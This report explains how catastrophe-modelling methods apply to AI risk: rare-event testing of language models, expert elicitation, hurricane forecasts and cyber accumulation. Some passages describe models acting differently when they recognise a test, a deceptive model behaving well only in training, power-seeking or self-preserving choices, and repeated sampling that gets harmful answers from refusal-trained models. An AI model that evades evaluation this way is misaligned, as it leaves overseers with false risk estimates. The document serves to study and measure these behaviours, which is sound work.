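Losses can also grow after the event, as they did while houses in New Orleans stayed wet. If a popular AI coding tool put the same security flaw into the software of 10,000 companies, they would all need the same few specialists in the same week. Many would wait months, and attackers could use the flaw in the meantime. Multiplying the usual cost of repairing one company's software by 10,000 would greatly underestimate the total loss.

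## Tests of rare behaviour in AI models

Engineers can learn how buildings fail without waiting for a disaster. On a shake table, a platform driven by hydraulic pistons, they can reproduce the motions of a recorded earthquake under a full-size house. In a wind tunnel, they can raise the wind until the roof comes off. These tests measure damage at an exactly known intensity, but only for a few buildings. Modelers therefore combine them with insurance claims, which cover thousands of real houses, although nobody measured the wind at most of them. The tests show which part gives way first and at what load, and the claims show how much damage follows in houses of varying age and workmanship. The resulting vulnerability function does not include how often winds of a given strength occur.

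AI developers can run similar tests, with the advantage that they can test the same model they plan to release. A shake table destroys a house that only resembles the ones people live in, whereas a developer can run the model itself millions of times and count the harmful answers. The chance of a harmful answer to a given query corresponds to the vulnerability function, and the mix of queries that users send corresponds to the hazard.

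### Why a small test misses rare behavior

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a billion, at random. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a billion queries is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a dangerous answer with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per query would appear on about 92% of days. A test of 1,000 queries would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion test queries without a failure, by the same rule that applies to years without a catastrophe.

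Asking a model the same question many times reveals more than asking it once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. For each request, they first took each model's most likely answer, then drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
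|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An attacker who can repeat a request for free may therefore not need a clever prompt. But another language model judged the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of requests appear to get a harmful answer. Olmo's low figure suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. When harmful answers are this rare, though, wrong flags can still affect the results as much as real harmful answers do.

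### Extrapolating from a small test set

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test set. The method estimates each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk often comes from the few largest, so the method predicts how large the largest will be when many more people send queries.

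The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line. This assumes that the tail's shape parameter is zero instead of estimating it from the data.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behavior about 1 time in 32,000, the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 2,400, and the worst in a million about 1 time in 340.

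Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers calculated the chance that four Anthropic models would reply with one particular sentence of harmful information, then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made the forecasts by fitting a line to the ten highest scores and, for comparison, by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

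| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test requests | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 test requests | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |

The line is clearly the better method, but its errors are large. In the paper's headline result, 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% did. If that 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error in the table, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The line underestimated only 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve, so it tends to err on the cautious side.

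Forecasts were much closer, within a factor of about 1.5 on average, when Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. This task was easier because the probabilities had to be large enough to measure with a few hundred answers per request. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. A developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has made the model favor the bad option. In those cases, the method's average error was 14 percentage points, only slightly below the bell curve's 18.

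These forecasts extended at most about a thousandfold beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. In the example above, if the exponent kept shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in a billion would produce the behavior about 9% of the time. If it shrank by only a tenth at each step beyond the first 1,000 queries, the figure would be about 0.07%.

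### Making failures more common on purpose

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, so that the model complies with harmful requests more often. They then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 to 1,000 samples, this gave roughly the same results as plain sampling with 10,000. The method can fail without warning if the original model can go wrong in a way that the altered one hardly ever does.

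Because these estimates take less computation, the researchers could also test how much wording matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing. A test set with one wording per question could easily miss a danger that ordinary users would run into.

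Angell and colleagues nevertheless report that estimates from one set of queries accurately predict the worst case among unseen ones. Their test was easy, because they split the 7,725 rephrasings at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%. Almost every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of one they had already measured, and the forecast covered only 2.3 times as many queries as the sample it was based on.

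Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered. Their program has it write many answers in parallel, and repeatedly drops some of the partial answers that look harmless and copies those that seem likely to become harmful, adjusting each one's weight to keep the estimate unbiased. They tried it on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1 time in 80,000. The average of 40 runs came within a few percent of the reference value, but the spread between runs was larger than that value. The reference value was based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million and could easily be off by a quarter, so the close agreement was partly luck. The best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but some were worse.

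### Estimating the risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wants a way to estimate a model's risk of failure even when nobody can find an input that makes it fail. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant that must never suggest building a doomsday device. Testers might find no prompt that triggers this suggestion, but the assistant could still make it in circumstances they can't reproduce. The hardest case is a model that behaves well whenever it might be in training and badly otherwise.

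The Center proposes to calculate the probability from the network's internal structure. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once, and each is strongly active 1 time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But the features may not be independent, just as the three safeguards with a shared weakness were not. If a hidden aim switched on all 20 features together once in a billion queries, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁹. A useful method has to find such connections between features inside the network.

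Wu and Hilton (2024) offer a better argument for the approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They point out that estimating the probability of an output can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. One example is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Anyone can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though finding an input that gives that output is infeasible.

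In the Center's first test of the idea, researchers fed random strings, built from sources such as Python code and Spanish text, to three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model predicting a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. The researchers chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they established with about 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

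Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected their estimates for the search. Two others did not search. The better of these split each of the model's final internal states into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and searching worked better.

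In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the winning search methods often failed on the rarest tokens, finding no examples and returning a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not know those probabilities. The pairing method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

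Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. At each stage it keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and explores around them. The final estimate is the product of the stages' probabilities, as in an event tree. The method was less biased than pairing, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low. It scored best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while pairing scored best when underestimates counted much more. A developer worried about catastrophe should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

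In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved it for one simple type of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and uses the network's weights to calculate how each layer changes them, without ever running the network. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error under 30%. Random sampling with that many runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

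However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and a model would get a dangerous tendency from training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method must work on trained networks to be useful in practice, and suggests that it would need "advice" about which patterns in the weights matter. The Center has since opened a public contest to improve the estimates, again for random networks.

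The Alignment Research Center eventually plans to train a model until its estimated chance of causing catastrophe is acceptably small, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Such training also rewards changes that lower the estimate without lowering the risk, so the Center wants an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it. No such estimator exists yet for the models people use.

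### From a bad answer to a catastrophe

Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Even a small departure from this can account for most of the risk. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary query in a billion, but to 1% of queries that use a new trick. If one query in a million uses the trick, those queries produce about 90% of all harmful answers, and a test set without them would underestimate the rate of harmful answers by a factor of 11.

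A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and that some behave better when they do. Researchers disagree about how well models can tell when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), a post by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that the leading models are "not that eval aware" and that people read too much into inconsistent behavior. Suspicion distorts a risk estimate if a model is more suspicious in tests than in real use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would behave much the same in both.

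Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 10,000 but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate will be ten times too low, and if it recognizes 99.9%, a thousand times too low. Running more tests reduces the random error in the estimate but not this bias. An evaluator could correct for the bias by measuring how often the model recognizes a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its output.

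The Alignment Research Center argues that even a model skilled at deception would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of a catastrophic act in testing would be tiny but far higher than an honest model's. A good enough estimate of this probability could expose the deceptive model. The method depends on an automatic detector that recognizes a catastrophic action when the model proposes one, which the Center doesn't yet know how to build.

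The rate at which a model gives bad answers, even if measured perfectly, is not the rate at which it causes catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model has to trace how a model's capabilities lead to harm. For example, one of the target sentences in Jones and colleagues' test named two household products that give off chlorine gas when mixed, a danger that bleach makers warn about on the bottle. A model that wrote this sentence would have broken its rules but given an attacker almost no additional help.

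In an invented example, a model receives 2.5 billion queries a day and gives one harmful answer per billion, or about 900 a year. If 1 in 10,000 of those answers leads to a serious attack, and 1 in 100 attacks kills more than 50 people, an attack this deadly happens about once in 1,100 years. Testing the model can accurately estimate only the number of harmful answers. If the probability that an answer leads to an attack and the probability that an attack is this deadly could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from once in 11 years to once in 110,000 years.

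The chain from output to harm is shorter for AI agents, because an agent's output can be the harmful act itself, such as deleting a hospital's records. Running many tests on agents is harder, because a single task can take hours. The results also depend on how realistic the simulated environment is. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering, partly because anything longer would have required too much computing.

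## Structured expert judgement

Even a perfect test of an AI model would not measure some steps toward harm, such as how often a dangerous answer leads to an attack. Modelers fill such gaps with expert estimates, as they do for most vulnerability functions. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates. Panels usually skip the testing because experts are consulted on questions whose answers nobody knows.

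### Three procedures

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often for three rounds. They usually stay anonymous so that junior experts don't defer to famous ones. The rounds clear up misunderstandings, but they can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) asks each expert for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the first two. The fourth number matters because people mean different things by "plausible". Two experts might both give a range of 100 to 500 attacks a year, one with 90% confidence and the other with 50%. The experts discuss their differences with a facilitator and then privately make second estimates, which the organizer combines.

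Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the third procedure, the classical model, in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that the organizer mixes the questions of interest with calibration questions, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The organizer then scores the experts on the calibration questions in two ways.

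An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall outside the ranges. The chance of three or more misses is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The full score also depends on how the answers fall around the medians. Narrower ranges give a higher information score. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

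Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten calibration questions. Ben's ranges are much narrower, but he misses more often.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers outside the 90% range | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Information | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.038 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that a certain kind of cyberattack will cost more than $1 billion next year, and Ben gives 0.1%. The simple average is about 5%, while the weighted average is about 9.4%. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, but accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so Ben can't make up for his misses by giving narrow ranges. The classical model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a minimum, which the organizer chooses to maximize the combined forecast's score. If that minimum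 were 0.05, Ben would get no weight.

### Do the weights help?

Real panels often look like this example. In one study that Colson and Cooke describe, nine specialists estimated the damage that ship-borne invasive species had done to the Great Lakes. The specialist with the widest ranges was the most accurate, scoring 0.45, and the one with the narrowest was the least accurate, scoring about two billionths. Performance weighting gave weight to only two of the nine. The resulting combined forecast scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 under equal weighting, although the two methods produced similar median estimates of damage.

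In other cases the weights change the answer. *Weighing Scientists*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study by Willy Aspinall of how long British dams would take to fail. The best estimate was 70 days with performance weights and 6.5 days with equal weights, but the comparison does not show which was right.

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies from 2006 to March 2015. Of about 320 experts, all established in their fields, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the ratings tracked experience and publications but not accuracy, so peer ratings cannot replace a test.

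Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested them on other questions. They split each study's calibration questions into two groups, set the weights with one group and scored the combined forecast on the other, repeating this for many splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.1% if the two methods were equally good.

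This is good evidence that accuracy carries over from one question to another in the same field, but weaker evidence about the questions of interest, which are usually harder and further from the data. The true answers to those questions later became known in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33.

### The hurricane forecasts for 2006–2010

Hurricane forecasts are an exception, because people can soon check them against what happened. In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS brought the hurricane scientists Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders together in Bermuda. The Atlantic had been producing more storms since 1995, and RMS wanted a hurricane rate for the next five years to replace the long-term average in its model.

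The accounts of this meeting are hard to reconcile. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* (Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat) presents RMS's method as a formal elicitation with a neutral facilitator and a report that the experts approve. But Elsner told a newspaper reporter, "We were just winging it." According to *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research pointed toward the Carolinas and RMS expected most of them in Florida, but the facilitator said there was no time. The four scientists gave different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States rose from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

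That change and related ones raised the model's expected losses by 40% nationwide. Clark's article in Risk Management (2009), an actuaries' newsletter, reports that EQECAT raised its figure by 35–37%, and that AIR raised its own by 40% for 2006 and then cut the increase to 16%. The three firms were not independent, since Elsner and Emanuel, half of RMS's panel, had also reviewed AIR's method.

A.M. Best, which rates insurers' finances, began to test companies against the five-year model, and St. John reports that the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. Florida requires a state commission to approve any catastrophe model used to set premiums. RMS withdrew the five-year model after learning that the commission's reviewers planned to reject it.

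The next five years were quiet. PropertyCasualty360 reported in January 2011 that Karen Clark, who by then ran a consultancy, had compared the three forecasts with the insured losses. The firms had published percentage increases, so she converted the increases into dollars using a long-term average of about $10 billion a year.

| Forecast for 2006–2010 | Insured hurricane losses | Multiple of actual losses |
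|---|---|---|
| EQECAT | $68.2 billion | 4.5 |
| RMS | $67.2 billion | 4.4 |
| AIR | $60.4 billion | 4.0 |
| Long-term average | about $50 billion | 3.3 |
| Actual losses | $15.2 billion | 1 |

The long-term average was also far too high. It accounts for about $35 billion of RMS's $52 billion error, and the panel's adjustment accounts for the other $17 billion. The forecasts were therefore less accurate than the long-term average alone, but most of the error came from a run of quiet years that no method had predicted.

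Clark objected mainly to inferring storms on land from storms in the Atlantic. The 2010 season was among the busiest on record, yet no hurricane reached the United States. Pielke (2009) supports her in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, which found that the number of named storms explained only about 21% of the variation in hurricane landfalls from 1966 to 2008, and that the increase in activity had occurred in the eastern Atlantic, far from the American coast. Clark had a commercial interest too, since she had founded AIR and was now selling advice on how to use such models, but the landfall data are independent of her.

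RMS replied that she had misunderstood the forecast. In a statement to PropertyCasualty360, it said that its model estimates the average number of landfalls over many five-year periods and doesn't predict the number in any one of them. EQECAT added that the choice of starting year was critical, since losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion from 2004 to 2010. EQECAT's point is weak because the firms already knew about the 2004 and 2005 seasons when they made their forecasts, so including those years would not test the forecasts.

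One quiet period can count against an average, though RMS is right that it can't refute one. By Pielke's figures, RMS expected 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year and the historical record suggested 1.5. Four hurricanes struck in the five years. If landfalls are independent, the chance of four or fewer is about 2% at RMS's rate and 13% at the historical rate. Exactly four landfalls are about five times as likely at the historical rate, so someone who thought the two rates equally probable in 2005 should by 2011 have given RMS's rate about a 16% chance.

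Robert Muir-Wood of RMS had offered another defense in 2007, which Pielke published in full in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (2007). He wrote that RMS had announced the forecast of higher activity but "did not originate it", because it came from an independent panel. The 2008 panel casts doubt on that defense. RMS gave seven scientists 30 tiddlywinks each and asked them to distribute these among 39 statistical models according to how much they trusted each one. Pielke, one of the seven, thought the set of models was biased upward. Afterwards he had a random number generator rank the models, and the result nearly matched the panel's. St. John reports that Pielke concluded the panel had been worth no more to RMS than "a bunch of monkeys".

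The average of many votes spread over 39 models will usually be close to the average of the models, so the match doesn't prove that the scientists knew nothing. But it does mean that whoever chose the models largely determined the answer. The new rate for major hurricanes was 0.8 a year, which removed more than a third of the original increase over the historical average. Brokers told St. John that many insurers that had quickly adopted the higher rate disregarded the lower one.

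Cooke's weights might have shown that some of the scientists consulted for the 2005 forecast were overconfident, but they could not have brought the forecast down to the historical average. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, and all four estimates were above the historical average. Weighting also can't account for the views of people who were not invited. There was little to score the scientists on, since Pielke found no method that had shown skill in real forecasts of landfalls one to five years ahead. He warned against trusting whichever method did well next. One set of 20 models gave landfall rates from 8% below the historical mean to 43% above it, so at least one was almost certain to forecast better than the mean by luck, and it would take decades to tell luck from skill.

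### What 272 specialists expect from AI

Researchers who estimate extreme risks have long relied on expert opinion, often gathered with little formal procedure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 such estimates and recommended wider use of Delphi and related methods. The largest such study for AI so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in June 2026. In it, 272 specialists from 37 countries answered questions online in three rounds from September to November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them. About 79% completed all three rounds.

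Specialists rated only the kinds of risk they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 points over the five levels of harm twice, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. The catastrophic level began at $100 billion in losses, but the level below it stopped at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss did not fit any level.

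| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | 95% interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals show only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar specialists, and the average could differ from the truth by much more. The study included no calibration questions and weighted every answer equally, and its report describes the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

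The numbers may be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its risks and to answer a survey about them. Of the 826 people whom the organizers invited by email or through colleagues, 20% took part, and others nominated themselves. The form of the question may also have raised the numbers. A specialist who had no idea and spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest figures in the table. Even with safeguards, the figure for catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, as one would expect if people are reluctant to give any level almost no points.

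The safeguards column is probably more useful, because a tendency to give high estimates affects both scenarios. The panel expected safeguards to cut the danger from competition by more than half but to make less difference to the concentration of power. Even this comparison is rough, because each specialist had to imagine what "pragmatic" safeguards would be.

### SaferAI's human and simulated experts

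SaferAI asked for much more specific judgements about how AI changes each step of a ransomware attack on a small firm. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading an online discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert judged ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 judgements.

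The researchers had no true answers to compare with these estimates, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Comparing range width with distance from the group can catch carelessness, but it would also penalize an expert who was right to be confident in an estimate that no one else shared.

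SaferAI relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight models. The five experts it simulated gave much lower estimates of quantities than the nine humans did, and they agreed with one another more. Their closer agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because all five were simulated by the same language model and would share its mistakes.

The simulated experts did worst on very large losses, where a catastrophe modeler most needs help. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the humans gave more weight to such losses, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern and sometimes even estimated less harm. A second round, which usually improves human estimates, did not improve theirs. A language model can cheaply provide a first draft of the thousands of numbers a catastrophe model needs, but these results give no reason to trust its estimates of very large losses.

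Both AI panels worked remotely. Colson and Cooke note that experts in a set of remote panels for the World Health Organization did worse than those in the 33 studies, nearly all of which took place in person. They suspect that the remote format may be the reason, though the panels also differed in other ways.

### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate. For months they made forecasts, argued in teams and tried to change one another's minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the tournament's estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap.

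For AI disasters by 2030, the tournament's estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the 21.5% at the top of the 2025 panel's list. Most of that difference could come from the threshold for a disaster, which was about 800 million deaths in the tournament and one million deaths or $100 billion in losses in the later study.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on standard tests of mathematics and knowledge, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all subjects, however, the Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. Forecasters with better short-term records were not clearly more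 or less worried about extinction.

### Can near-term accuracy set the weights?

The AI specialists' better record on AI progress is some reason to give them more weight on extinction. Several arguments for catastrophe depend on very capable systems arriving soon, which is Carlsmith's first premise, and a forecaster who keeps underestimating progress probably gives that premise too low a probability. Colson and Cooke's cross-validation also suggests that accuracy on one set of questions in a field carries over to others.

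Near-term AI questions are not independent. Ten questions about test scores, prices and new products may all depend on how fast the technology advances. A forecaster who misjudged only that pace could miss all ten, and the classical model would treat these as ten separate mistakes and give a score of one in ten billion. An expert who happened to guess the pace correctly would look highly skilled for the same reason. A fair set of questions would have to include many that don't depend on the pace of progress, such as how often companies find intruders in their networks.

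Calibration questions also test the wrong part of the distribution. They test whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, which is weak evidence of how well the expert judges events they consider nearly impossible. Suppose Ana's ranges are perfectly calibrated, but events she gives a 1-in-1,000 chance happen 1 time in 100. An organizer would need about 300 independent questions about such events to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

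The subject matter differs as well. Skill at predicting what AI systems can do does not imply skill at predicting whether criminals will use them, whether a company will switch off a profitable product, or how governments will respond. Colson and Cooke accept that there may be no predictive expertise to find when an outcome depends heavily on people's behavior. They also insist that calibration questions come from the experts' own field and resemble the questions of interest, since otherwise nobody has reason to accept the weights.

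Performance weights therefore make most sense for single steps in a chain. SaferAI could ask its experts to estimate figures that security companies have collected but not yet published, such as the share of break-ins in which the intruder gained administrator privileges, and weight their estimates of that step by how accurate those answers were. No similar figures exist for whether a loss of control over AI would be permanent. A government that asks about extinction would learn more from the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4%, with the reasons for each, than from a weighted average.

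## Data on shared dependence and simultaneous losses

An insurer can count how many of its customers rely on the same supplier without asking an expert how often that supplier fails. Insurers in the 1930s similarly used pins on a map to see where the properties they insured were clustered. Both methods help insurers spot the danger of accumulation, in which many losses arise together because they share a cause.

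Insurers map exposure before they estimate frequency because the map shows how much one event could cost them. They can use it immediately to turn down another customer in the same place, whereas a reliable rate for a rare event might take centuries of data. RMS (2020) gives the example of an insurer that covers earthquakes in both Japan and California, knowing that no single earthquake will hit both, but is wary of covering two factories in the same river basin. Distance doesn't protect insurers in this way against a software failure, because firms on different continents may run the same program.

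### A thousand firms and one supplier

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a loss in any year, so it should expect 10 losses a year. If the losses are independent, the total is usually close to 10, and the 1-in-200-year total is about 19.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 firms depend on one supplier, which has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a failure that causes a loss at all of them. This adds an average of 3 losses a year (600 × 0.005). To keep the overall average at 10, assume that the firms' separate problems cause an average of 7 a year.

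| | Independent losses | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per year | 10 | 10 |
| Losses in a typical year | about 10 | about 7 |
| 1-in-200 year result | about 19 | about 600 |
| 1-in-200 year result with 10,000 firms | about 127 | about 6,000 |

When losses are independent, adding customers lowers the share of firms with losses in a 1-in-200 year from 1.9% to 1.3%, but with the shared supplier it stays at 60% however many customers the insurer adds. The insurer has a 90% chance of going 20 years without seeing the supplier fail. It couldn't then see the risk in its claims records, because they would show about 7 losses a year, fewer than in the independent case.

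The supplier's failure rate still matters, because a small change in it can greatly change the 1-in-200 year result. If the supplier fails once in 250 years instead of once in 200, and the average stays at 10, that result drops to about 17 losses, fewer than with no shared supplier. No insurer could distinguish those two rates using data. But 600 simultaneous losses are possible at either rate, and the insurer can get that number from its customers' lists of suppliers.

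### How cyber modelers trace common suppliers

Cyber catastrophe models are the nearest tested precedent for AI, because in both fields people create the hazard and it changes quickly. The three models with the longest history come from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's, which took over the RMS model. They mainly simulate malware that spreads through a common flaw, outages at cloud providers, and mass thefts of data. To estimate how many insured firms an event would hit, a modeler needs to know what technology each firm uses.

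Insurers rarely have this information. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran 50,000 insured firms through all three models, and fewer than 10% of the records included any data on technology (*Refocusing the Lens*, 2024). Each modeling firm fills the gaps differently, and their results differed most for small companies, whose records have the most gaps.

Even basic data about a company can be wrong. RMS (2019) describes a comparison of several cyber models in which the modelers' revenue figures for one company were $750 million and $75 billion. CyberCube's *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage* explains that models calculate lost income by multiplying a firm's hourly revenue by the hours of downtime and its profit margin. At a 10% margin, a 12-hour outage would cost this company about $100,000 on the lower figure and $10 million on the higher. The insurer Coalition reports that in another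 test, altering or removing details such as a customer's name or industry changed some models' 1-in-200-year loss by between −55% and +35%.

### Three estimates for the same portfolio

The broker Guy Carpenter built a portfolio to represent the world's cyber insurance, with $16.6 billion in annual premiums, and ran it through the three models for *Behind the Firewall* (2025). It adjusted the models' settings to make the results as comparable as possible.

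| Model | 1-in-50 year insured loss | 1-in-200 year insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest estimate of the 1-in-50 year loss is 3.7 times the lowest, and for the 1-in-200 year loss the ratio is 2.3. A loss of $24–25 billion is a 1-in-50 year event in CyberCube's model and a 1-in-200 year event in Cyence's. The 2019 comparison covered only 46 American companies. After the organizers left out one model as an outlier, the estimates differed by a factor of 4.1 for the 1-in-100 year loss and 6.7 for the 1-in-10,000 year loss.

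Guy Carpenter attributes the gap mainly to differing estimates of the share of firms one event would hit, and partly to differing estimates of how often events occur. So the modelers disagree most about accumulation, which their supplier data should settle. They were closest on data theft, which has many precedents, and further apart on cloud outages, which have few, though a year earlier the broker had found CyberCube's view of data theft to be an outlier.

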